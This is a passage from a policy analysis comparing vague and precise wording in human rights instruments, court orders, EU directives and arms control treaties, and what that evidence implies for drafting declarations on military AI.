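The Universal Periodic Review provides a much larger sample, with data on both adoption and performance. Under this UN process, other governments review each member state's human rights record about every four and a half years and make recommendations, which the state may accept or merely "note". Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, devised a scale that sorts the recommendations by their main verb, from those that call on the state to ask for help to those that call on it to take a specific action.

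*Evolution Not Revolution* (McMahon and Johnson, 2016) used the scale to analyse more than 46,000 recommendations from the first review cycle and most of the second. *Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, a Geneva group that follows the process, assessed how far states had carried out 11,527 first-cycle recommendations about two and a half years after their reviews. The table combines the two sources and omits the rare requests to seek help or share information.

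| Type of request | Example | Accepted | Fully carried out | Partly carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue advancing against torture | Over 90% | 30% | 34% |
| Consider | Consider alternatives to detaining migrants | Just over 50% | 26% | 21% |
| General action | Take further steps on access to education | 85% | 16% | 36% |
| Specific action | Commute all death sentences | Just over 50% | 13% | 22% |

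States accepted requests for general action far more often than requests for specific action. The gap grew from 25 percentage points in the first cycle to 34 in the second. In *Framing the Picture*, McMahon later counted almost 80,000 recommendations and found that states accepted 88 per cent of the softer types and 55 per cent of requests to consider a change or take specific action. These results fit the prediction that vague texts attract more adherents, and they come from a far larger sample than four declarations can provide.

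Wording alone does not explain whether states accept a request. States refused requests to "consider" a change nearly as often as they refused specific ones, even though considering a change requires almost nothing of a government. UPR Info explains that reviewers choose the verb to soften a request on a controversial subject that the state does not support. The softer verb might have raised acceptance, but it did not make up for the difficulty of the subject.

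Differences between the governments making requests also complicate the comparison. Specific requests made up 40 per cent of those that Western governments sent to one another, but only 17 per cent of those that African and Asian governments sent within their own regions. Governments accepted close to 90 per cent of requests within those two regions, compared with about 65 per cent among Western states. Friendly relations could explain both the less specific wording and the higher acceptance.

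States also took at least some action on more of the general requests (52 per cent) than the specific ones (35 per cent), which appears to contradict the Paris Principles study. But they fully carried out 16 per cent of general requests and 13 per cent of specific ones, so partial action accounts for 14 points of the 17-point gap in overall action. UPR Info concedes that even a minimal step can count towards a general request. A government can take a further step on access to education by opening one school, but a request to commute all death sentences gives it a much clearer target.

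States also acted less on specific requests because they had refused more of them. They acted on 55 per cent of the requests they accepted and 19 per cent of those they did not. Applying those rates to the first-cycle acceptance figures gives a gap of about 9 percentage points between general and specific requests, roughly half the gap UPR Info found. This estimate probably overstates the role of acceptance, because the accepted requests were already less demanding.

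Whether states acted also depended on the subject. They had taken no action on 77 per cent of the recommendations about the death penalty, but had acted on 78 per cent of those about HIV and AIDS. A fair test would compare vague and specific requests on the same subject, to the same state and from the same reviewer. Wording is usually linked to difficulty, but ignorance and haste had removed that link in the Paris Principles. The link remains in the Universal Periodic Review, which probably explains why the two sets of results differ.

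UPR Info received comments on only 56 per cent of the recommendations it asked about, and far more came from campaign groups than from governments. Its figures also record what happened after a review, whether or not the review caused it. China, for example, declined recommendations in 2009 to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, then removed 13 of the 68 crimes from the list in 2011, possibly for entirely domestic reasons.

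### Court orders and European directives

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments against states in the Americas that accept its jurisdiction. It orders remedies for each violation and later reports whether the state has carried them out. Staton and Romero (2019), in *Rational Remedies*, examined 292 of these orders from 45 cases that the Court decided between 2005 and 2009.

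The Court's orders in one case against Venezuela varied in clarity. It ordered the state to pay $75,000 for each of 37 prisoners whom state agents had killed. It also ordered a public apology within six months, without specifying the form, and a human rights training programme for police and prison officials, with almost no details. Staton and Romero counted the first two orders as clear and the third as vague.

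The Court found that states had complied with 40 per cent of the clear orders and 14 per cent of the vague ones. States delayed or resisted 74 per cent of the clear orders and 96 per cent of the vague ones. A second coder who had not seen the compliance reports reclassified the orders, and the pattern held. Clear wording was still far from sufficient, since states failed to comply with most of the clear orders.

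The chief weakness here is selection. The Court was much more likely to be vague about tasks like retraining a police force than about tasks like making a payment. Any finance ministry can make a payment, but retraining a police force is difficult, and the Court may not know how a particular country should do it. When Staton and Romero allowed the difficulty of a task to affect compliance directly, the estimated effect of clarity shrank. The effect remained in a separate test that compared orders of the same type. Such comparisons are possible because the Court's wording varied even on a single task. For example, it was vague in about half of its orders to investigate crimes. Staton and Romero treat the results as initial evidence of a causal effect and recommend "a healthy degree of skepticism".

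The Court's measure of compliance may also exaggerate the effect. The Court decides when a state has done enough, and a government that has run a short training course cannot prove it has satisfied a vague order. In the Universal Periodic Review, a similar course would probably earn at least partial credit. Vague wording can therefore lower a state's recorded compliance when an independent body judges the result and raise it when the standard is lenient. Governments judge their own compliance with the declarations on military AI, so the standard is likely to be lenient.

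Staton and Romero see a place for vague orders, because officials may know better than judges how to reform their own police. They argue that such orders need vigorous monitoring, so that the Court can benefit from local knowledge without letting states hide defiance. A 2024 article by Nicolás Buitrago-Rey and colleagues, summarised by the Kellogg Institute, favours "outcome-based specificity" as a way to balance clarity and flexibility. An order can specify the exact result and leave the method to the state. A military rule could similarly set a maximum rate of mistaken engagements in testing without prescribing how engineers should achieve it.

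European Union directives provide evidence from ordinary legislation. A directive sets goals that every member state must write into its national law by a deadline. Osnabrügge and Vannoni (2024), in *Quality of legislation and compliance*, studied 21 directives from 1999 to 2003 and 299 cases in which a state had to carry one out. A program scored each directive by subtracting its percentage of concrete words, such as "must" and "never", from its percentage of vague words, such as "may" and "perhaps". To measure compliance, they used law graduates' assessments of the national legislation instead of governments' own reports.

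States were less likely to transpose vaguer directives correctly and on time. The probability was 11 percentage points lower for a fairly vague directive (80th percentile of the vagueness scores) than for a fairly clear one (20th percentile). This estimate controls for governments' preferences, their administrative resources, the length of the directive and the discretion it gave them.

Osnabrügge and Vannoni found no significant evidence that vagueness harmed compliance more among governments that had opposed a directive, and the result also held for the ten least controversial directives. If governments mainly used vague wording as an excuse, the reluctant ones should have used it most. The pattern better fits the managerial school's view that officials try to comply but find the text hard to interpret. However, the study covered only 21 texts and could easily have missed a difference.

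Counting words is also a crude way to measure vagueness. The program counts "or" as vague, although "by land or by sea" is clear, and "may" can grant a clear permission. It does not check whether a word is unclear in its sentence. Newer work, including *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), tries to account for this context. Better measures would let researchers compare far more treaties, but they would not remove the selection problem, because even a perfect measure of the wording would not show why the negotiators chose it.

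### How far the findings apply to secret military systems

Linos and Pegram regard human rights as a hard test for any agreement. A state can credibly threaten to break a truce if its enemy does, but not to mistreat its own residents if another state mistreats its residents. They therefore expect firm wording to have at least as much effect in other fields. That reasoning depends on states being able to see what their rivals do. The law that creates a human rights institution is public, so anyone can check it against a list, but outsiders cannot check a foreign army's targeting software this way.

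Secrecy weakens the pressure that probably made the firm terms in the Paris Principles effective. A campaign group can embarrass a government for leaving a safeguard out of a published law, but not for a missing audit trail that the group has no right to inspect. Firm wording could still help inside a defence ministry, where lawyers and auditors with security clearance can compare practice with the text, but none of these studies measured that effect.

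The evidence applies best to commitments with publicly visible results, such as setting up a legal review office or publishing a policy on autonomous weapons. Linos and Pegram measured institutions when states founded them, and a ministry writing its first policy on military AI is in a similar position. A firm list of what the policy must contain might influence that ministry more than it would influence an army with settled habits.

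Precise wording also does not remove states' temptation to cheat, which can be much stronger in war than when they design a human rights agency. States disobeyed most of the Inter-American Court's clear orders, even though the orders were binding and the Court monitored each one.

The acceptance rates from the Universal Periodic Review may understate how many states a precise military text would lose. In the review, a government can refuse one specific recommendation and accept the rest. But a government usually has to endorse or reject a political declaration as a whole, so a single demanding clause could lead it to reject the entire text.

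The shift that Linos and Pegram suspect among authoritarian governments would be a particular danger for a text with uneven wording. The Pathways call fairly plainly for legal reviews but only loosely for human involvement. A defence ministry could open a review office while letting its systems choose more targets on their own, then cite the office as proof that it took the declaration seriously.

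## Arms control cases

Arms control agreements often concern weapons that governments hide from their rivals, so they are a closer parallel to military AI than human rights agreements are. The cases below differ in which words were disputed, whether anyone left them vague on purpose, who could interpret them, what outsiders could inspect and what the parties did afterwards.

### "Other physical principles" in the ABM Treaty

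The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. Much of its wording was exact. Its agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required at least 1,300 kilometres between the centres of the two permitted defence areas. They also fixed the power of one radar, multiplied by the area of its antenna, at three million.

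The negotiators were less exact about weapons that did not yet exist. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. But The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* also include Agreed Statement D, under which limits on future systems based on "other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion". This made the treaty ambiguous as well as vague about weapons such as a laser on a satellite. The laser would be space-based, so Article V seemed to forbid even testing it. But it would also use a new physical principle, so a lawyer could argue that only Statement D applied and that testing was allowed until the parties agreed otherwise.

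The ambiguity mattered little until the Reagan administration began its Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts. The next day Nitze, who advised the president on arms control, warned McFarlane in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that lawyers were divided. He recalled that in 1972 the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems. The Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment.

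This history suggests that the vague wording hid a real disagreement. By 1985 the two governments had swapped positions, and the United States wanted the freedom that it had tried to deny the Soviet Union. A government that accepts an ambiguous clause cannot be sure which reading it will prefer later.

Nitze also saw that a permissive reading could help the Soviet Union, which the United States was already accusing of breaking the treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Another agreed statement exempted large radars for tracking objects in space, without qualification, and the Soviet Union said Krasnoyarsk was one of these. The American accusation depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty. If Washington read single sentences in isolation to permit its lasers, Moscow could defend its radar the same way.

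The new reading met immediate opposition. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, the Soviet Union said the American programme would violate the treaty, and many European allies also objected. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Within weeks, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading, although it considered the broad one fully justified.

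Supporters of the broad reading had a respectable legal case. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the text was "at best ambiguous" and clearly treated new technologies differently from old ones. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, reached a similar conclusion in a study for Congress. But the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* pointed out that both countries had followed the narrow reading for 15 years. Senator Sam Nunn defended the narrow reading by citing what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. Congress then restricted spending to tests that complied with that reading.

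No court ever ruled on the question. Opposition from a rival, several allies and a legislature that controlled the budget deterred the government from acting on the permissive reading. Declarations on military AI have weaker protection against such readings because governments can endorse them without legislative approval, and so do not have to explain the text to legislators who could later hold them to that explanation.

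### A purpose test with no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The drafters based the test on purpose because no list could name every germ a laboratory might later create. An anthrax culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be illegal in a weapons factory.

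The rule is general in Canfil's sense, but it is also vague because it does not specify how much anthrax a state may keep for a vaccine programme. States never set up inspections to check how much anyone had. They can consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The officials did not need to interpret the convention's term "protective" loosely, because they denied that the programme existed, and a stricter definition would not have exposed it.

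The open terms mattered more in disputes over research that a government was willing to defend. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. American officials considered the work defensive. Critics answered that the convention bans weapons "designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes and contains no exception for studying them. No institution had the authority to settle the dispute.

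States began negotiating in 1995 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing commercial and military secrets. This argument has some merit for biology, since a few fermenters can serve civilian or military purposes. It would also apply to military software.

The lack of inspectors also harms innocent states. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and most of the other members abstained. The request failed, but the Council had no inspection findings to refute the charge.

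The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted twenty years later, shows that a treaty can combine a purpose test with inspection. It uses a similar test but adds lists of dangerous chemicals, declarations of stocks and factories, and a permanent inspectorate. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, and inspectors can compare that limit with what they find. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but investigators from the treaty's own organisation identified it as responsible.

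### An explosion that nobody defined

In the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, states promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The text, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), does not define either phrase. The words "any other" are general but clear, and cover explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. It is unclear how small a release of nuclear energy must be before it no longer counts as an explosion.

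The nuclear powers had argued about this in private. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* recounts that in June 1995 the American defence secretary acknowledged that officials were considering permitted yields from zero to "even several hundred tons". Later that month India proposed to ban "any release of nuclear energy" from assembling or compressing nuclear material. Western diplomats derided the draft and did not take up India's offer to revise it.

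The negotiators knowingly left the term undefined, and they had some good reasons. India's draft definition would have banned certain fusion research while allowing explosions for peaceful purposes, which India said it opposed. But the United States had already decided at the start that seeking a definition was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic", according to an official American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*.

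Five governments then clarified the scope of the test ban by reading the proposed text more strictly, without changing it. In August 1995, after protests and boycotts over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, France announced that it would accept a complete ban. The next day President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Britain followed in September, and by May 1996 China and Russia had also accepted a ban without a threshold.

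This is one of the most encouraging cases for defenders of open wording. The text survived a dispute that a technical definition might have prolonged, and its accepted meaning became stricter before the treaty opened for signature. The undefined term allowed the stricter meaning, but the change depended on public pressure and on the American president overruling the Pentagon.

Some doubt remained about what counts as zero yield. The American analysis lists laser fusion and subcritical experiments, which do not sustain a chain reaction, as permitted, even though some permitted activities may release nuclear energy. But Britain had spoken of banning test explosions that involved any release, "no matter how small". The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that a collection of statements is not an agreement. It cited a commission appointed by the US Congress, some of whose members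 thought that other countries might feel free to test at yields of hundreds of tons. In 2009 the commission unanimously recommended that the five nuclear powers agree on a precise definition, but they have not done so.

In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. American officials then accused Russia and China of breaking their commitments, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). One accusation depends much more than the other on how the commitments are worded.

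Russia is accused of conducting "supercritical" experiments, which produce a small chain reaction, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. These breach the treaty only if zero yield is accepted as the standard. China is accused of setting off an explosion at the Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* records an American official's claim that the Chinese military hid its testing because it knew that the testing violated its commitments. That claim assumes that China reads the ban as the United States does. China says it has "never" broken the treaty, Newsday reported. It has not argued that a small explosion would be legal.

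The dispute with China is therefore about what happened, so a better definition would not settle it. A second American official said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a probable explosion of magnitude 2.75. Floyd (2026), the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation, confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The organisation's network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that, so the data could not show their cause.

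Inspectors might have learned more at the site. But the treaty permits inspections only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including by the United States, China and Russia. The United States also suspects China of "decoupling", or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

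The missing definition could still matter. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) maintains that all five nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. But according to RFE/RL, an American official said that testing on an equal basis would mean no longer keeping to strict zero yield. Governments created the zero-yield standard largely through public statements and could weaken it the same way, without amending the treaty.

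### From "shall not" to "called upon"

The UN Security Council changed a clear command into a request when it revised its rules on Iran's missiles. In Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, it decided that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". In Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it "called upon" Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

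In 2010, UN Security Council Resolution 1929 said that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". In 2015, Resolution 2231 only "called upon" Iran not to do so, and covered only missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them. Experts can estimate from a missile's range and payload whether it can carry a nuclear warhead, but it is much harder to establish whether its engineers designed it for that purpose. Iran said that none of its missiles were designed to carry nuclear warheads. Iran had wanted the missile restrictions to end altogether. The Council had the stricter 2010 sentence in front of it, so the looser wording was clearly deliberate.

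Differences in wording between two UN resolutions affected how others judged Iran's missile launches. Iran tested a medium-range missile in October 2015, while Resolution 1929 still applied, and a UN panel of experts found that the test violated it. Iran launched more missiles in March 2016, after Resolution 2231 had taken effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called those launches "inconsistent with" the resolution but did not call them a violation. Russia's ambassador argued that a country can ignore a call, such as the one in Resolution 2231, but cannot violate it.

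Iran publicised the launches, so confirming them did not require an inspector. The softer wording affected what other governments could say and made a united response harder. It is less clear that the wording affected Iran's conduct, since Iran also tested missiles under the binding ban.

The concession may still have been worthwhile. It helped to secure a deal with exact limits on Iran's nuclear programme, including a cap of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment, and wide access for inspectors. Defenders of vague wording have this kind of trade in mind. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until after the United States left the deal in 2018. When Iran later exceeded them, inspectors could measure by how much. By October 2024 it had about 182 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to inspectors' estimates that the State Department (2025)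 cited.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in Resolution 2231 to restore the earlier resolutions, including the "shall not" wording. Iran, Russia and China consider the restoration invalid. Governments now disagree about which text applies as well as what it means.

### Precise treaties and broken ones

The New START treaty, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011, shows how definitions can make inspection possible. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and set rules for counting them. Each warhead on a missile counted as one, and so did each heavy bomber, although some bombers could carry many more weapons.

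The bomber rule was a poor measure of firepower but an easy one to check. Inspectors could count aircraft at a base, but they could not observe in peacetime how many weapons crews might load in a war. An inspection team could also choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its front end, which the host could cover to protect their design. Each missile had its own identification number, so the team could compare what it saw with the host's declaration. The two countries carried out 328 inspections.

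Drafters of rules on military AI could learn from the bomber rule. The limit on engagements in the GGE's December 2025 draft was similar, because engagements can be counted even though they are a crude measure of human judgement.

Inspections stopped despite the treaty's precise wording. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them and suspended the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reported that the United States could no longer verify the warhead limit, while Russia claimed to be respecting it still. The limit of 1,550 was as clear as before, but without data and inspections there was little evidence of whether Russia was complying. The treaty expired in February 2026. An American official said that month that he knew of no informal agreement to keep its limits, according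 to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it did not prevent a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile within that range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres.

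The two governments disputed how far the missile could fly, not what "500 kilometres" meant. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was for use at sea or in the air, so Russia could disguise the purpose of the first tests.

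The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and outsiders could not determine the missile's range by looking at it or at the container Russia displayed to foreign military officials in 2019. The clear limit still helped the United States win over its allies, and NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia was in violation. The United States withdrew the following year. Precise wording had made the accusation easier to state and judge, but it did not provide a way to make Russia give up the missile.

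The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined a cruise missile in general terms, as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays aloft mainly by aerodynamic lift. Russia argued that this definition covered American armed drones, which hardly anyone had in mind when the treaty was signed. The United States replied that drones are reusable aircraft that return to base. A state with a new weapon may therefore dispute that a general definition applies to it, even when the wording covers the weapon.

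### Agreed statements and consultative commissions

Parties that find a treaty term unclear can sometimes avoid renegotiating the treaty by adopting an agreed statement, which records a shared reading of the term. A consultative commission gives them a regular, private forum for writing these statements and discussing suspected breaches. Unlike a court, the commission can decide nothing unless both sides accept it.

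According to NTI, the ABM Treaty had such a commission, and Agreed Statement D gave it the job of discussing future systems. In the 1990s the two sides used it to deal with another vague boundary. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, but it was unclear how these differed from defences against shorter-range missiles, which the United States wanted to improve. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how negotiators used speed and range to distinguish the two.

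Under the 1997 agreements, a system was outside the treaty's limits if its interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres per second and its owner did not test it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. An interceptor that flew at 2.5 kilometres per second could therefore be clearly legal. For one that flew at 4.5 kilometres per second, the two sides agreed some restrictions but otherwise left each country to judge its own compliance.

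The numerical limits in the agreements settled the easier cases but left the most disputed ones open. The agreements never took effect, and even good clarifications would have been of little use once the United States no longer wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which it withdrew in 2002.

A treaty commission works best when both parties prefer a shared interpretation to their own. New START's commission also struggled with one of the treaty's few loose standards, which required converted launchers to be unable to perform their nuclear role. The United States converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers and stopped counting them, but Russia complained that it could not confirm that they met this standard. The two sides discussed the issue for years without settling it.

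The CTBT's zero-yield statements have a weaker status because each government made its own. The understandings that the chair of the autonomous weapons talks read aloud in September 2026 are weaker still. The next drafters could improve on this with little effort by attaching agreed statements to any instrument and creating a commission to add more.

### A political declaration on explosive weapons

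The closest parallel to the military AI declarations is the political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which states adopted in Dublin in November 2022. Like them, it concerns conduct in war, is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It covers the bombing and shelling of towns. Action on Armed Violence, a British group that compiles casualty reports, has consistently found that about nine in ten victims of such attacks are civilians.

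Campaigners wanted states to promise to avoid using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns, but several military powers objected to anything that resembled a ban. The compromise commits states that endorse it to policies that include "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when civilian harm is likely. "Restricting" allows some use, and "as appropriate" lets each armed force decide how much.

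The hedged wording probably helped adoption. More than 80 states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the declaration at its launch, and a handful joined over the next three years. Russia, Israel and China did not join. REAIM's loosely worded texts also attracted some military powers but not others.

Action on Armed Violence recorded more civilian casualties from explosive weapons in 2023 than in 2022, and more again in 2024. Much of the increase came from Gaza and Ukraine, where Israel and Russia used most of the heavy weapons. Neither state had endorsed the declaration, so the totals are poor evidence that endorsers broke their commitments. They do show that the declaration did not create a norm strong enough to restrain states that had not endorsed it.

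The conduct of states that endorsed the declaration is more informative. In April 2025 an American air strike hit a detention centre for migrants in the Yemeni city of Saada and, according to the Houthi authorities, killed at least 68 people. Lawyers could ask whether the strike broke IHL, which is binding, but the declaration added no clear test because the United States could argue that it had restricted its use of force as far as it considered appropriate. In the same year the Pentagon moved to cut offices it had created to reduce civilian harm.

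The declaration has had some practical use because its endorsers agreed to meet and review its implementation, and campaigners can ask them at those meetings what they have changed. Endorsers have mostly reported early steps such as policy reviews and training. These steps may eventually affect how forces fight, but the available counts cannot show whether they have saved lives.

### What the comparison supports

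The table sets the cases side by side.

| Agreement | Disputed point | Deliberately open? | Who interpreted it | What outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Testing of "other physical principles" | Largely | The two parties, with a commission | Some tests, by satellite and radar | US returned to the narrow reading, then left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "No justification" for peaceful purposes | Yes, to cover new agents | The parties | Very little | Secret Soviet programme |
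| CTBT | "Nuclear explosion" | Yes | Each government | Larger explosions | Zero-yield standard, now in dispute |
| Resolution 2231 | "Called upon", "designed to be capable" | Yes | A divided Security Council | Missile launches | Launches continued, with no agreed finding of violation |
| New START | Conversion of launchers | Unclear | The two parties, with a commission | Missiles and bombers, until 2020 | Russia stopped inspections |
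| INF Treaty | Range of the 9M729 | No | The two parties, with a commission | Only what intelligence could detect after 2001 | US accusation, then withdrawal |
| 2022 declaration | "As appropriate" | Yes | Each endorser | Many attacks and casualties | Early policy work, no clear effect on conduct |

Vague wording and weak inspection cause different failures. Everyone could see Iran's launches in 2016, but governments could not agree that they were a violation because the wording was vague. Clearer wording would have helped. The Soviet anthrax programme was clearly illegal, but outsiders could not see it, so inspectors would have helped there. A promise to use "appropriate human judgement" in a secret targeting system is both vague and hard to inspect, so correcting only one of these weaknesses would achieve little.

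The wording can also determine how useful inspectors are. Under New START's counting rules, inspectors knew what to look for, and under the limits on chemicals, they could compare a stockpile with a set number. Inspectors enforcing only the biological convention's purpose test would have found equipment and cultures, and then had to judge what the owners intended.

Political will mattered in every case, but wording also had an effect. American leaders kept the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty while their allies and Congress valued it, and Russia abandoned inspections under a far more precise treaty. Precise wording did not change what either government wanted, but it helped others recognise a breach and agree to call it one. This is most useful when a government cares about its reputation or its allies' support.

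Famous disputes are not a random sample of agreements. Suppose diplomats write 600 vague clauses and 400 precise ones, and 2 per cent of each kind lead to a famous dispute. A historian of those disputes would find 12 vague clauses and 8 precise ones, and might conclude that vagueness causes trouble, although the risk was the same for both. The historian would also miss violations that nobody discovered and treaties that were never concluded because a negotiator insisted on exact wording.

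The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only", a vague phrase that has caused very little argument. The parties can inspect one another's stations at any time, and they have had little military reason to cheat there. These two conditions are unlikely to occur together for autonomous weapons.

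## How open terms in human rights treaties gained content

In most of the arms control cases, the parties had to interpret the vague terms themselves. Several human rights treaties use equally vague terms but have a court or an expert committee to interpret them. These treaties provide the best historical evidence in favour of open wording, because some of their vaguest phrases now place real demands on governments even though nobody has amended the text.

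### "Progressive realization" and the minimum core

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, includes rights to food, housing, health care and education. No poor country could guarantee all of these at once. Under Article 2(1), each party therefore undertakes to "take steps", to the "maximum of its available resources", towards achieving the rights "progressively" and by "all appropriate means". A government that did very little could claim that it was making slow progress with the money it had, by the means it considered appropriate.

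The covenant did not create a committee to judge such claims. Governments reported to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which first passed the reports to a working group of governmental experts, a body rather like the GGE. In 1985 the council decided to replace the group with the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose 18 experts take no instructions from governments. Three years after its first meeting, the committee published its interpretation of Article 2(1) in *General comment No. 3* (1990).

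The experts accepted that progressive realization was "a necessary flexibility device", but they gave it limits:

- The duty to take steps applies soon after a state joins, and the steps should be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". The experts noted that the French text uses a verb meaning "to act".
- A government that deliberately moves backwards, for example by closing clinics, must fully justify doing so.
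- Every state has a "minimum core obligation". If any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education, the experts presume that the state is in breach. It can blame a lack of money only if it shows that it made every effort to meet these needs first.

The minimum core puts the burden of proof on governments that fall short of it. Suppose that in two equally poor countries a fifth of children get no schooling. One government has spent all it can on schools, while the other has built a presidential palace. Both could claim gradual progress under the treaty text alone, but the general comment requires each to explain the shortfall, and only the first government has a good explanation.

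The covenant does not contain the phrase "minimum core". The committee based the idea on more than a decade of state reports, including those its predecessor had examined, and argued that without a minimum core the covenant would lose much of its purpose.

The experts also addressed "appropriate", a word that recurs in the military AI texts. Each government chooses its own means but should explain why it considers them the most appropriate, and the committee makes "the ultimate determination" of whether the government has met the standard. The word is still as vague as before, but governments are no longer the only judges of their own compliance.

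### An eviction in Madrid

Since 2013, a complaints procedure has allowed the committee to apply these ideas to individual cases. People in states that accept the procedure can complain if national remedies fail. In *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007), written while governments were negotiating the procedure, the committee predicted that complaints would strengthen its interpretation of the covenant.

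One complaint came from Mohamed Ben Djazia and Naouel Bellili, who rented a room in Madrid with their two small children. According to the committee's decision, published by the United Nations, Ben Djazia applied for public housing many times between 1999 and 2011 without success. His unemployment benefit ended in 2012, and a court evicted the family in October 2013. They spent ten days in a short-stay shelter and then four nights in their car. In 2012 and 2013, Madrid's housing institute sold 2,935 homes to private investors.

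Spain argued that this was a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, and that officials had helped the family as far as their resources allowed. The committee accepted that the eviction was legal, but found that the authorities had not done everything necessary to provide alternative housing. Spain had to show that it had done so, according to UN News' *Spain's eviction violated family's human rights, say UN experts* (2017). Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, called the decision the committee's strongest finding yet against backward steps.

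The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has still not settled how much "the maximum" is. It has set no share of a national budget, and in 2007 it promised to respect each state's judgement about the best use of its money. It has not put a figure on "any significant number" either. The committee has also been inconsistent about the minimum core. In a 2000 general comment on health, it declared that nothing could justify failing to meet core obligations, but in 2007 it again allowed states to plead a lack of resources.

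Domestic courts have adopted only part of this interpretation. South Africa's constitution also uses the phrase "progressive realisation", and in the *Grootboom* case of 2000 its Constitutional Court accepted the committee's reading of it. But the judges declined to define a minimum core for housing, partly because they lacked information about people's needs. They asked instead whether the government's housing programme was reasonable, and found it unreasonable because it offered nothing to people in desperate need. Irene Grootboom died in 2008 without having received a proper house.

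Governments often fail to carry out the decisions of UN committees, which lack the binding force of court judgments. A 2010 review by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, found that states had responded satisfactorily to only about one in eight of the violations identified by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights. In the Madrid case, campaign groups and the family's lawyer did much of the monitoring of Spain's response, according to Social Protection and Human Rights' *The Right to Adequate Housing in Spain*.

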